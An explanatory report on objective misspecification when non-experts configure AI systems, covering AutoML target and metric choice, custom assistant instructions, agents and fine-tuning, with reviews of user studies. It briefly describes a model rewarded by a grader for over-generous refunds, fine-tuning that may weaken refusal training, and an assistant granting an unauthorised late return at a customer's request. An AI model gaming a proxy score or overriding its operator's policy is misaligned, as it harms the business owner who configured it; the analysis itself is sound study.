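# Objective misspecification when non-experts configure and fine-tune AI systems

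## How non-experts tell an AI system what they want

Objective misspecification is a gap between what a person wants from an AI system and what the goal they gave it rewards or specifies. Researchers first studied it mostly in systems that specialists built, where an engineer wrote a scoring function and the software found a way to score well without doing the job. Now many of the people who set goals have no training in machine learning. A teacher writes standing instructions for a chatbot, an office manager connects an agent to the company calendar, and an analyst uploads a spreadsheet and picks a column to predict. Each has given the system a goal, even if they wouldn't call it one, and the system has only what they stated to work from.

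### One wish, stated five ways

Suppose the owner of a small online kitchenware shop wants help with the sixty emails she gets each day. If a friend asked what she wanted, she would say something like, "Answer the easy ones quickly and correctly, be fair to people, and pass the difficult ones to me."

She could express that wish through AutoML, software that automatically chooses and trains a predictive model from data, a target column and a metric that the user supplies. She exports two years of emails to a spreadsheet, with a column showing whether she dealt with each one personally, and asks for the model that predicts that column most accurately. The software tries many models and keeps the one with the highest score. Her goal is now represented by that column and an accuracy score, but the column includes emails she took on because she had a free Sunday, and it marks emails she should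 have taken on but missed as routine.

A shop owner could also write instructions for a custom assistant, which is a general chatbot given a standing role through a user's written instructions and files, with no change to the underlying model. The best-known kind is the custom GPT. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, it combines instructions on behaviour, tone, goals and boundaries with reference files and selected tools such as web search. The shop owner might write, "Be friendly, answer questions about orders from the attached returns policy, and send anything complicated to me." How well this conveys her goal depends mostly on how the assistant interprets "complicated".

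If the shop owner wants the emails sent as well as drafted, she needs a no-code agent, which is a custom assistant that she can build without programming and that can also act through connected tools and accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user explains the job and ChatGPT helps to define the steps, connect the tools and test the result. The user decides which data and tools the agent can reach, which actions it can take, and when it must ask for approval, such as before sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. The shop owner might connect her mailbox and her payment account and allow refunds of up to £20, but that limit doesn't specify when the agent should give a refund.

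She could also teach by example through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. She picks fifty old emails and her best reply to each. She never writes down a rule, and the model learns whatever the replies have in common, including habits she has never noticed in herself.

Last, she could write a scoring rule for reinforcement fine-tuning. In this kind of further training, the model produces many answers, and training pushes it towards those that a grader scores highly. The user chooses the grader, which can be a rule, a program or a second model. Hers gives one point for a reply under 120 words and up to five more based on a second model's estimate of how satisfied the customer would be. Generous refunds reliably satisfy customers, so this grader would probably reward the model for offering them.

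The satisfaction score and the column of emails the owner handled herself are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what a person cares about. Some notation helps distinguish the two main kinds of failure. Let U(b) be how good a behaviour b is by the owner's considered judgement, and S(b) how well it does under the goal she stated. The system looks for behaviours with high S. The goal is misspecified when the behaviour with the highest S has a clearly lower U than another the system could have produced. The goal is underspecified when it leaves several behaviours open and the system picks one the owner did not want. In that case, S(b₁) and S(b₂) are equal and U(b₁) is much lower than U(b₂), but the system produces b₁.

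The notation fits a metric or a grader exactly, since both produce numbers. It fits written instructions only loosely, because nothing computes a score for "be friendly". The distinction still matters in practice. A grader that scores refunds too highly ranks the wrong behaviour above the right one, so more training makes the behaviour worse. The instruction "Send anything complicated to me" doesn't rank any behaviour wrongly and only needs another sentence or two of detail.

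### Where the gap comes from

A bad reply to a customer can have different causes. The owner may not have decided what she wants. If she has never decided whether a loyal customer who is a week past the returns deadline should get a refund, she has no decision to convey through a column, prompt or grader. She may also have decided but stated it badly, writing "small refunds" when she means refunds up to £20. Or she may have stated it well, but the system generalises wrongly. For example, she writes that the assistant must never promise a delivery date unless the order page shows one, and forty messages into a conversation it promises a date that the page does not show.

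One rough way to tell these problems apart is to show the owner the bad reply. If she hesitates, or her verdict changes from one day to the next, she has not settled what she wants. If she objects at once, the next test is to give her instructions to a competent new employee. If the employee makes the same mistake, the instructions are at fault. Otherwise, the system generalised from them incorrectly. A more capable model may fix faulty generalisation and may guess better at what a vague sentence meant, but it cannot supply a returns policy that the owner has not yet chosen.

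Vendors' advice tends to assume that customers can already say what they want. In Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage*, a post from November 2026, customers first define success, "including quality, latency, cost per task and data residency", and then test candidate models against that definition. Defining success first is sensible, but for many people it is the hard part.

When people use examples to tell an AI system what they want, it is hard to tell whether they stated it badly or the model generalised badly, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes a sample training file of ten questions and answers for a chatbot that is "factual" and "also sarcastic". Asked who discovered Antarctica, the bot names Bellingshausen and Lazarev and adds a remark about what every school teaches. All ten questions are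 general knowledge with one right answer, so the file fits both "always be sarcastic" and "be sarcastic about trivia". Microsoft offers the file only to show the format and warns that ten examples are too few to change a model's answers noticeably, but a thousand examples of the same kind would still fit both rules. If a company trained on them and the model then gave a sarcastic reply to a customer whose dog had died, the company could blame the examples, which never covered such a case, or the model, since a sensible person would have known better.

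### What each method changes in the model

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which words it is likely to produce after any given text. The developer sets them by training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. A custom assistant's instructions normally go in a system prompt, which is text that the software places before the user's conversation. The system prompt doesn't alter the weights, but it changes the model's behaviour considerably, though only while the prompt is present. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a guide for developers, therefore goes too far when it claims that prompting does not change a model's behaviour.

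Fine-tuning changes a model's weights or adds new ones. In supervised fine-tuning, each line of the training file holds a prompt x and the desired answer y, which the software splits into tokens (short pieces of text) y₁, y₂ and so on. The training process computes the probability the current model gives each answer token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁). A falling loss means that the model reproduces the examples more closely, but it is not evidence that they were the right examples.

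Microsoft uses a less compute-intensive variant, low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a rank-16 correction needs about 131,000 new numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The size of the correction is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour can change.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected score. The model is not given a target answer to copy. Microsoft also sells direct preference optimisation, a method between reinforcement fine-tuning and training on target answers, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each pair.

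Companies pay for fine-tuning partly to save money. *Beyond the Prompt* gives accuracy of 70 to 80% before fine-tuning and 88 to 95% after, with prompts cut from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400. These are a vendor's ranges rather than results from a single measured run, but the shorter prompts are plausible because the model has been trained on what the prompt used to spell out. However, Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message after training as during it, because the model may not perform as expected with a different one. Even tidying up the instructions after training changes the conditions under which the owner's examples applied.

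Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. Customers never asked for this refusal training and may not think about it. Fine-tuning alters the behaviour of the same network, so researchers ask whether training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is someone who configures or trains an AI system without training in machine learning, however skilled they are in their own field. The shop owner, a hospital consultant and an accountant are all non-experts, and so is a software engineer with fifteen years' experience who has never trained a model. Much of the apparent evidence about "ordinary users" of fine-tuning is about people like that engineer.

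The design of fine-tuning services also suggests that few shopkeepers will train a model unaided. On Microsoft's platform, a customer can start a training job from a form by choosing a base model, a method and a price tier, uploading a file, and leaving the technical settings at their defaults. But the file must be in JSONL, a format that holds one structured record per line, with a particular text encoding, and Microsoft automatically checks its format and size. By the start of 2026, Microsoft had added a service that turns uploaded documents into training examples, which makes the process somewhat easier. The customer still needs a cloud subscription and the right account permissions, and the guides include Python code.

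Some assistants and agents appear to be meant for people without engineering skills. OpenAI describes custom GPTs as no-code, and its launch post for workspace agents quotes a manager at the software company Rippling, who reports that a sales consultant built, evaluated and refined an agent "without an engineering team". This testimonial is decent evidence of who the product is for, though weak evidence of how well such agents work. A study of how developers write graders therefore bears only indirectly on a shop owner's instructions to an assistant, and a laboratory test of a model alone has no user whose wishes could be misstated or misunderstood.

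### What people can build with in December 2026

The tools have changed a lot within the year. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, and both OpenAI and Google are replacing the custom assistants that most non-expert builders know. The main dates are listed below.

| Date | Service | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI fine-tuning | Closes to organisations that have never used it | OpenAI |
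| 2 July 2026 | OpenAI fine-tuning | Closes to organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days | OpenAI |
| 26 October 2026 | Custom GPTs | Creation ends in affected Enterprise workspaces | OpenAI |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI's Agent Builder | Scheduled shutdown | OpenAI |
| 11 December 2026 | Custom GPTs | Standard retirement date | OpenAI |
| 6 January 2027 | OpenAI fine-tuning | Remaining customers can start no new jobs | OpenAI |
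| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions at OpenAI | Shutdown, fine-tuned versions included | OpenAI |

Together, the last two rows mean that a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the final permitted day will have about a week to use the result, because OpenAI will keep running a fine-tuned model only until it retires the base model.

The same model will be available for longer at Microsoft, which has committed to keeping training open for the GPT-4.1 family until at least 14 April 2027 and will let customers run what they have trained until October of that year. In May 2026, Microsoft's list of trainable models also included four with open weights, which anyone can download: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. Reinforcement fine-tuning was available on OpenAI's o4-mini. Microsoft added the GPT-4.1 models as possible graders in April (Microsoft,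 2026) and opened reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 to approved customers in May. The newest addition, Programmed Training, suits specialists better than non-experts because the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft supplies only the hardware. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists it as a public preview.

Google and Amazon also sold supervised fine-tuning in 2025, on Vertex AI and Bedrock respectively, and Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning that December. OpenAI's changes that year are a reason not to assume that such terms will last. However, a provider cannot withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, and it does not screen what people do with that copy on their own machines.

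Custom GPTs still work in early December, but people can no longer create new ones on personal accounts. OpenAI is steering their makers towards plugins, which bundle instructions, reference files and connected apps. Some Enterprise customers have until 11 February 2027, according to OpenAI's help pages at the start of November, or 28 February, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications staff last checked on 4 December. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* that Gems, Google's equivalent, became read-only on personal accounts on 17 November and will disappear from them on 17 December. Business accounts keep them until at least March 2027 and education accounts until June. Comms With AI found no plans to retire similar tools on Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude.

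Google's replacement for Gems is the skill, a file of instructions that the assistant loads when a task seems to call for it. Users opened a Gem deliberately, and its instructions applied only to that conversation. A skill can start automatically, and several can run in one chat, so its author must also specify when the instructions apply. Files attached from Google Drive update in real time, so an assistant its author tested on Monday may be using a different returns policy by Friday.

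Agents for the general public need even less instruction. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that Plus subscribers worldwide could use dots, personal assistants that take on continuing responsibilities across a user's apps. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that the price of a television the user bought has dropped by $300, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never asked for a refund, so the dot had to work out what she wanted from her connected accounts, what it had learned about her, and whether she approved the request.

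## Choosing what to predict and how to score it in AutoML

Of the five ways to state a goal, AutoML lets the user say the least about what she wants. The owner of the kitchenware shop can write her assistant a paragraph about being fair to people, but an AutoML tool takes only a table, the name of one column to predict and the name of a score. She makes few choices and the search that follows is ordinary arithmetic, so AutoML is a good case for studying exactly how a goal goes wrong.

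### From a table to a leaderboard

Suppose the shop also sells a monthly subscription box of kitchen goods, and the owner wants to know which customers are about to cancel so that she can offer them a discount. She uploads a table with one row per customer and columns such as account age, recent orders and complaints. She picks the target, the column the model will learn to predict, which here records whether the customer cancelled. Then she picks a metric, or accepts the one the tool offers, and starts the search. An hour later she has a leaderboard, a ranked list of the models the tool tried and their scores.

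During the search, the tool tries many pipelines. A pipeline is a complete recipe for getting from the raw table to a prediction: how to fill gaps, how to rescale numbers, what type of model to train and with what settings. The tool holds back some rows for validation, trains each pipeline on the rest and measures its error on the rows it held back. Let P be the set of pipelines, f_p the model that pipeline p produces, D_val the validation rows and L the loss, a number that is low when the predictions are good. If the metric is accuracy, L is one minus the accuracy. The search looks for

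p* = argmin_{p ∈ P} L(f_p, D_val),

which is the pipeline with the lowest validation loss. Many tools repeat the process with different rows held back and average the losses, a procedure known as cross-validation.

The vendor supplies P. The owner supplies the table, including its target column, and the metric, which determines L. She may be able to set a time limit or exclude some types of model, but that only changes which pipelines are compared. Her other preferences affect which pipeline is selected only if the data or the metric represents them. For example, she might prefer not to pester loyal customers with discounts, or care most about people who have been with her for five years.

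When a tool compares many pipelines on the same rows, the winning score is usually a little too high because it is partly due to luck. In *EasyClassifier*, Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) measured this effect while testing a free tool for researchers who do not program. They split each of ten public datasets in half three times, applied common practice to one half and checked the winning model on the other. The reported score overstated balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, by 2.9 percentage points on average and by 9.9 points on a dataset of 183 rows. Most of the excess came from reporting the winner's own score. On an artificial dataset with random labels, the best of seven classifiers still scored 55.6% in the comparison, against 50% for guessing.

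The remedy is to score the winning model on rows that weren't used to choose it. EasyClassifier does this by default, which cut the average overstatement to 0.7 points, and it tells users not to report the scores in the comparison table. Even an unbiased score only shows how well the model predicts the chosen column by the chosen metric.

### Picking a column that stands in for the real aim

Target columns are often proxies, because tables record events and people usually care about something the events only indicate. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, gives the example of predicting whether people enjoy a mobile app. Because enjoyment is hard to define, practitioners suggest predicting the number of sessions per week instead. They add that defining the right prediction goal often matters more than choosing an algorithm, and that a few hours spent on it can save weeks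 of work later. Session counts are a sensible starting point, but a user who repeatedly reopens the app because a payment keeps failing would score high on enjoyment.

"Cancelled" has problems similar to those of enjoyment, though it looks more factual. Some customers pause their subscription and never restart it. Others have stopped opening the boxes but haven't yet noticed the charge on their card. If the owner counts only formal cancellations, the model will learn to predict who fills in the cancellation form.

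A less obvious mismatch is also possible, because the owner wants to know which customers a discount would keep, while the column records who left. A discount may not keep a customer who is about to move abroad, even if the model correctly predicts that they will cancel. Predicting the effect of a discount requires records of past offers and what happened next, preferably with a random group of customers who got no offer for comparison. Few small shops have these records, so predicting cancellations may still be the best available substitute.

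Software can catch the more basic mistakes. EasyClassifier rejects a target column that has the same value in every row and warns about one that has a different value in every row, such as a customer number. These checks help establish that a model can learn to predict the column, but whether the prediction is worth having depends on what the owner plans to do with it. EasyClassifier also suggests the most likely target, which the user can accept by pressing Enter, making it easier to choose a column without considering how the prediction will be used.

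### Rare events and unequal mistakes

Suppose the owner chooses to predict cancellations, and 200 of her 10,000 customers will leave next month. A model that flags nobody is right about the 9,800 who stay, so its accuracy is 98%, but it finds none of the leavers. A second model flags 600 customers, of whom 140 are leavers. It wrongly flags 460 people and misses 60 leavers, so it is right about 9,480 customers and its accuracy is 94.8%. If the metric is accuracy, the search selects the model that flags nobody.

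If each offer costs $10, each customer kept is worth $200, and, for simplicity, every leaver who receives an offer stays, the second model's offers cost $6,000 and keep customers worth $28,000. That is a net gain of $22,000, compared with zero for the first model.

Other metrics also fail to capture some errors. Precision is the share of flagged customers who leave, and recall is the share of leavers whom the model flags. The table adds two more models, both useless or worse.

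| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 98.0% | undefined | 0% | 50.0% | $0 |
| Flags one customer, a leaver | 98.0% | 100% | 0.5% | 50.3% | $190 |
| Flags 600, including 140 leavers | 94.8% | 23.3% | 70% | 82.7% | $22,000 |
| Flags everybody | 2.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 50.0% | −$60,000 |

A model that correctly flags a single leaver and no one else scores highest on precision, while one that sends a discount to all 10,000 customers scores highest on recall. This matters when a tool offers few metrics. A data scientist who took part in Sun, Song and colleagues' *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) recalled a platform that reported only precision for classification, not accuracy or the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

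The right model in this table has the highest balanced accuracy, but the metric does not reflect the shop's costs. It gives one percentage point of leavers (2 people) the same weight as one percentage point of stayers (98 people). A change that caught two more leavers and wrongly flagged 98 more stayers would leave balanced accuracy unchanged. The owner would gain $380 from the leavers, spend $980 on the stayers and lose $600 overall.

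Most classifiers can give each customer a probability p of leaving, so the owner can ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and set the cut-off to suit her decision. An offer is worth sending when 200p is greater than 10, which means p is above 5%. Flagging only customers above 50% maximizes accuracy, but it misses everyone between 5% and 50%, who are also worth an offer. The 5% cut-off works provided the probabilities are roughly right, so that about one in ten of the customers scored at 10% does leave.

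It is optimistic to assume that every leaver accepts. If only a fraction s of them stay, the second model's net gain is 28,000s − 6,000 dollars, which is positive if s exceeds about 21%. The owner can probably judge whether her discounts work that well, though she would struggle to say whether 94.8% accuracy is good.

### Columns that contain the answer

Leakage is the use of information in training or testing that will not be available when the model makes real predictions. Suppose the shop's table has a column of exit survey scores. Only people who cancel receive the survey, so a filled cell means the customer has left. The search will favour any pipeline that relies on this column, and the validation score will be close to perfect because the validation rows contain the column too. When the owner wants predictions about current customers next month, the column will be empty for all of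 them.

One of Hassanat and Altarawneh's test datasets shows how easy this mistake is to make. The task is to predict low birth weight, and one column is the baby's weight, which defines the answer. The researchers removed that column before testing. A beginner might keep it because it looks highly relevant, and then be pleased with the result.

Leakage also has more technical forms. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), a tool that looks for leakage in programmers' notebooks, reports three kinds: overlap, where the same data appear in training and testing; preprocessing, where steps such as filling gaps use the test rows; and multi-test, where someone repeatedly uses the same test rows to choose between models. An AutoML tool can prevent much of this by design. EasyClassifier, for example, fits each preparation step on the training rows alone. The exit-survey problem is harder for a tool to prevent,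 because it depends on when and why the shop filled in the column. The owner can check for it without any statistics by asking, for each column, whether she would have known the value on the day she needed the prediction.

Professionals make these mistakes too. Hassanat and Altarawneh cite a survey in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors from leakage in 329 published papers across seventeen scientific fields.

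### Training data unlike later cases

Validation rows come from the same table as the training rows, so a good score is evidence about customers like those in the table. If the owner raises her prices in January, or starts advertising to students after years of selling mostly to retired people, last year's customers are a poor guide to who will leave in February. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) lists such changes, along with leakage, among beginners' pitfalls. Holding back the most recent months for validation, instead of random rows, gives a fairer test of a model that has to predict the future, but it cannot account for changes that have not happened yet.

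Using the model can also change the data. If the discounts work, customers who were about to leave will stay, and next year's table will not distinguish them from customers who were never going to leave. A model trained on that table may learn that the warning signs are harmless. To avoid this, the owner has to record who received an offer, which means adding a column before she knows she needs it.

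### What studies of users have found

Researchers have mostly interviewed specialists about AutoML. For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 analysts and managers at organisations from tiny consultancies to companies with more than 50,000 staff. Eight were active users, ten were experimenting, and the rest knew about the technology but had no plans to use it. Only one was close to a non-expert. Many worried about what untrained colleagues would do. One feared that people would "make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them". Another compared careless use to "giving a loaded gun to a child" and wanted to restrict the tools to data scientists. These fears fit the errors above, but they are specialists' expectations and do not show how often untrained users make such mistakes.

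For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work and classed two of them as novices. One was the chief technology officer of a machine-learning software company, who had eight years' experience in machine learning and no formal training. The other, who managed a supply-chain programme, was one of four participants who reported turning business requirements into machine-learning objectives. All four did this by hand, before the tools searched for models.

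One data scientist in the same study described a tool that reported 94% accuracy and 94% precision. When the team tried the model, they "didn't see anywhere close to that". They spent a couple of hours working out how the model was built, and the participant eventually went back to building models by hand. Leakage or unrepresentative data could explain the gap, but the cause is not clear from the interview. Someone with the skill to test a model independently, as this team did, is better protected than someone who has only the leaderboard.

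Between May and July 2022, Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 users with two to sixteen years of machine learning experience. The more experienced users checked results with several techniques and customised their tools. The less experienced relied more on the platform's features and seldom worked around its gaps, so they are more likely to go without a metric that the platform lacks.

But data scientists could not set the goal from technical experience alone. A research manager in that study, whose company builds models for traditional industries, described a project to optimise a supply chain in which the data scientists did not know what level of stock was reasonable until they had talked to people in the industry. He considered turning such knowledge into an objective the most valuable part of the work and something that AutoML could not do. A shop owner starts with some of this knowledge,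 an advantage that specialists tend to leave out of their warnings.

Some studies have watched beginners at work, which is better evidence than interviews. In *Towards Evaluating Exploratory Model Building Process with AutoML Systems*, Hong, Castelo and colleagues (2020) recruited 41 people with a background in social science and little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each had 45 minutes of training on one of three AutoML systems, then built one model to predict how legislators voted on a state immigration policy and another to predict incarceration rates in American states. Participants finished sooner than the systems' builders had expected and seldom went back to refine a model. In one system, only four people used the screen for comparing models.

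Some participants also had trouble with the confusion matrix, a table that counts each type of right and wrong prediction. This is worrying because the table would show the shop owner that her 98% accurate model had found none of the 200 leavers. Hong and colleagues advised makers of AutoML systems to label such displays clearly and add a sentence or two of example interpretation.

The study could not show whether people choose good goals, because the researchers gave participants the target. The researchers did not record the models' performance, partly because participants could choose different metrics, which made scores hard to compare. They also doubted that accuracy was a good measure of success in an exploratory task. Other studies have also supplied the goal. In the user study for *XAutoML* (2022), a tool for inspecting AutoML's results, participants with a healthcare background received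 a dataset with 11 features and were told to predict a high risk of stroke.

In *A Neophyte With AutoML* (Bezrukavnikov and Linder, 2021), the lead author, who had little experience of machine learning, tested three AutoML tools on data from a competition he had recently entered. The task was to predict which of four age groups bank customers belonged to from their spending. The competition had already set both the target and the metric, which was accuracy. The four groups were about equal in size, so accuracy was a reasonable choice and guessing would score about 25%. The paper is therefore a fair but very small test of what a beginner can do once someone competent has chosen the target and metric.

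None of these studies directly measured how well lay people choose a target or a metric. *Model Sketching* (Lam, Ma and colleagues, 2023) did examine problem formulation, in a study of 17 machine-learning practitioners. Building quick, rough models from concepts such as profanity or sarcasm helped participants notice gaps in how they had formulated the problem. Lay users probably leave such gaps too, but that is an inference from the results for practitioners.

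### Lay people who train classifiers

The closest thing to direct evidence of lay people's goals comes from a study of children. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) worked with 14 children aged 7 to 13, who used Google's Teachable Machine to train image classifiers with a webcam. The children chose the classes themselves, mostly origami shapes, and showed the camera examples of each. The screen showed a confidence score for each class, and several children kept training until the score reached 100%.

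They used that score as a proxy for success, but a model could reach 100% without recognising origami. One boy held up a blue shape while wearing a blue coat, and the model based its predictions on the coat. Another pair's model responded to a child in a tie-dye shirt who had been standing in the background. These goals were underspecified, as defined in the previous section, because a model could tell the pictures apart equally well by the shape, the coat or the shirt.

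An eight-year-old called John (a pseudonym) had a classifier that wavered when somebody else tried it, so he covered the whole camera with a sticker to remove the background. The confidence scores improved, but the classifier now detected only colour. He had raised the scores by making the task easier, which adults also do.

The children found many of the faults, mainly because the researchers asked them to swap models. A classifier that had worked for the child who trained it often failed when someone else's face was behind the same piece of paper. Swapping is an easy way to test a model on data unlike its training data, and it requires no knowledge of statistics. However, adult helpers asked leading questions during the sessions, and the children had practice in evaluating new technology, so others might find fewer faults on their own.

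Adults have shown similar habits. For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) interviewed and surveyed people without formal training who built models for their own purposes. According to Dwivedi and colleagues' summary, non-experts treated accuracy as the only measure of performance and trusted their models more than experts did. To improve a model, they tended to add as much data as possible, paying less attention to its quality or to the balance between classes. In the shop's case, a model that flags nobody would still be 98% accurate after more data of the same kind was added.

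The children did better than the adults on class balance, which was roughly even in 51 of the 63 classifiers they trained. That may be because they created their examples on the spot and could see how many they had, whereas the shop owner's table already has 49 people who stayed for every one who left.

Beginners can now also ask a chatbot to write or repair the modelling code. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) reports a study at a Canadian research university in which people who had taken an introductory course or taught themselves used ChatGPT to debug a faulty machine-learning script while thinking aloud. The script trained a random forest, a common type of model, and measured its F1 score, so here too the participants started from a task someone else had defined. When an agent writes the whole program, the user may never see a menu of metrics, because the metric is set in a line of code. But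 an agent, unlike a form with a drop-down list, can ask what the user plans to do with the predictions and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

### Whether automation helps novices

The case for AutoML is strong once the goal is fixed. In Bezrukavnikov and Linder's test, the best tool, AutoGluon, scored 59.7% after training on 1,000 rows, against 58.6% for a model whose settings professional data scientists had chosen. The professionals' model scored higher with 250 and 500 rows and trained much faster, but a beginner using default settings had come close to expert results. In *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering*, Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues (2023) ran 12 tools on two collections of software developers' comments to recognise positive and negative sentiment, and found that AutoML could produce better models than those researchers had trained and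 tuned.

The alternative to an analyst's quick AutoML model is often no model at all, according to one of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees, who said that people with doctorates could always do better but are busy. The supply-chain manager in Xin and colleagues' study valued being able to use machine learning without "a massive engagement with multiple consultants". Others used AutoML for rough prototypes that exposed problems in the data before anyone had spent much money. Trying a model on last year's customers and then discarding it would take a shop owner only an afternoon.

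Another interviewee thought that 80% accuracy would be fine for many business purposes. That may be true, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the event is and how much each mistake costs. In the shop's example, 80% is far below the accuracy of always predicting that the event won't happen, but a model with 80% accuracy might still make money if most of its mistakes cost little.

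The argument against automation is that it removes the work during which people used to notice such problems. Someone who builds a model by hand has to look at the columns, and may wonder why the exit-survey score is blank for 98% of customers. A novice who uploads the table and reads the top line of the leaderboard has fewer chances to notice this. Ease of use also lets more people act on a model, including people who cannot check it.

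Restricting the tools to data scientists would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also exclude the person who knows why customers leave from building the model. On present evidence, automation helps with the search and with some technical leakage, but much less with deciding what to predict. The owner's knowledge is most useful for choosing the target, spotting columns filled in after the event and estimating how much each kind of mistake would cost the business. She is most likely to need help turning those costs into a metric or a cut-off.

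## Writing instructions for a custom assistant

Unlike an AutoML tool, a custom assistant lets the shop owner write whatever instructions she likes. The difficulty is then what she leaves out, because the assistant has to reply to every customer, including those whose situations she didn't anticipate.

### How standing instructions reach the model

The owner's instructions are the system prompt that begins every new chat. If the owner corrects the assistant in one chat, other chats are unaffected unless she also edits the instructions.

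OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from different sources when they conflict. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and nobody else can override them. The developer's instructions come next, followed by the user's. In a custom assistant, the shop owner takes the developer's place and her customers are the users, so if she forbids discussion of other shops' prices, a customer's request for a comparison should not override her rule. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to obey both developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer, such as requests for self-harm instructions.

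The defaults rank below all of these and are OpenAI's best guess at good behaviour when nobody has stated a preference. A user can shift the default tone just by writing in a certain way, but only an explicit instruction can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

If the owner doesn't mention a case, the assistant follows either the provider's default or the customer's request. Suppose she has written nothing about late returns, and a customer asks the assistant to treat his late return as on time. His request is the only instruction on the subject. A well-trained model probably won't invent a generous policy for him, but nothing the owner wrote prevents it.

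*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) includes a request that the writer of the system prompt seems not to have foreseen. The prompt sets up a proofreading assistant. If the user's first message doesn't ask for proofreading, the assistant must assume that the user wants awkward parts fixed and rewrite the entire message. The test user asks for a catchy slogan for a fitness app. Read literally, the instructions require the assistant to rewrite that request instead of writing the slogan.

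Some people never write their assistant's instructions directly. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) describes how chaplains used OpenAI's GPT Builder, which let users either type instructions into a form or describe the chatbot in conversation. If they described it in conversation, ChatGPT interpreted the description and updated the configuration. These users may be relying on instructions they have never read.

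### What people do when a prompt fails

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of how non-experts write instructions for chatbots. The researchers asked ten people without AI expertise to improve a GPT-3-based chatbot that talked a user through a recipe. A no-code tool let participants edit the instructions, chat with the result, collect conversations that had gone wrong, and check new versions of the instructions against those conversations.

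Participants mostly ignored the systematic testing. They chatted until the bot made a mistake, added an instruction to fix it and tried again. If the next reply was good, they usually considered the problem solved, and if it was bad, they often concluded that the model couldn't do what they wanted. They also wrote instructions as they would to another person. A human cook who hears "don't skip the oven temperature" will usually work out that other temperatures matter too, but GPT-3 often did not make such inferences.

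A laboratory study of ten people can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are. Some of the failures were also due to GPT-3, which ignored plain instructions that later models follow. The habits have appeared elsewhere, though. *Botender* (2025), which presents a tool for communities that design chatbots together, lists as a known problem that non-experts revise a prompt for the one situation they have in mind and overlook how the change affects other situations.

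An open-ended task like the recipe bot makes it hard to tell whether people are bad at writing instructions, judging answers or fixing mistakes, because someone who accepts a wrong answer never tries to fix it. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by judging the answers for their participants. They recruited 120 students at three American institutions who had completed one programming course. Each student saw eight small problems and described in English what the program should do. The problems were shown as example inputs and outputs, so there was no wording to copy. OpenAI's Codex model wrote a program from each description. The platform then ran tests and showed which had failed, and the student could edit the description or move on.

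Even with this help, only 24% of attempts worked, though students eventually solved 57% of their problems. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt and another gave up after 26, so lack of effort was not the main obstacle.

The model's behaviour made it hard for students to learn from failure. When they resubmitted an unchanged description, Codex usually wrote a different program. One student asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" In 104 other submissions, students changed the description and got the same wrong program again. Forty-six students thought the system looked for keywords, which led some to believe they needed more technical vocabulary.

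They were mostly wrong about that. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students from the same experiment. The researchers swapped technical terms for the words students tend to use, and vice versa, then ran the altered prompts on two Llama 3.1 models. Some loose terms, such as "set" for a list, made the results worse, but correcting the vocabulary of a failing prompt did not reliably fix it.

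The researchers then listed the facts, or clues, that each problem required and checked which ones the students had supplied. Students whose final prompt contained every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those who left out even one. In one problem, the program had to add up a grocery bill with tax. One student described the arithmetic correctly but failed, then passed after adding that the answer should have two decimal places. Many others kept rewording what they had already written. Students whose edits led back to an earlier wrong result eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students whose edits never did.

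These students had some programming experience, and code is a stricter test than customer service, so the percentages don't apply to a shop's assistant. Codex is also long out of date, although the same prompts were still difficult for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The finding about missing facts is more likely to last, because it concerns what the writer supplied.

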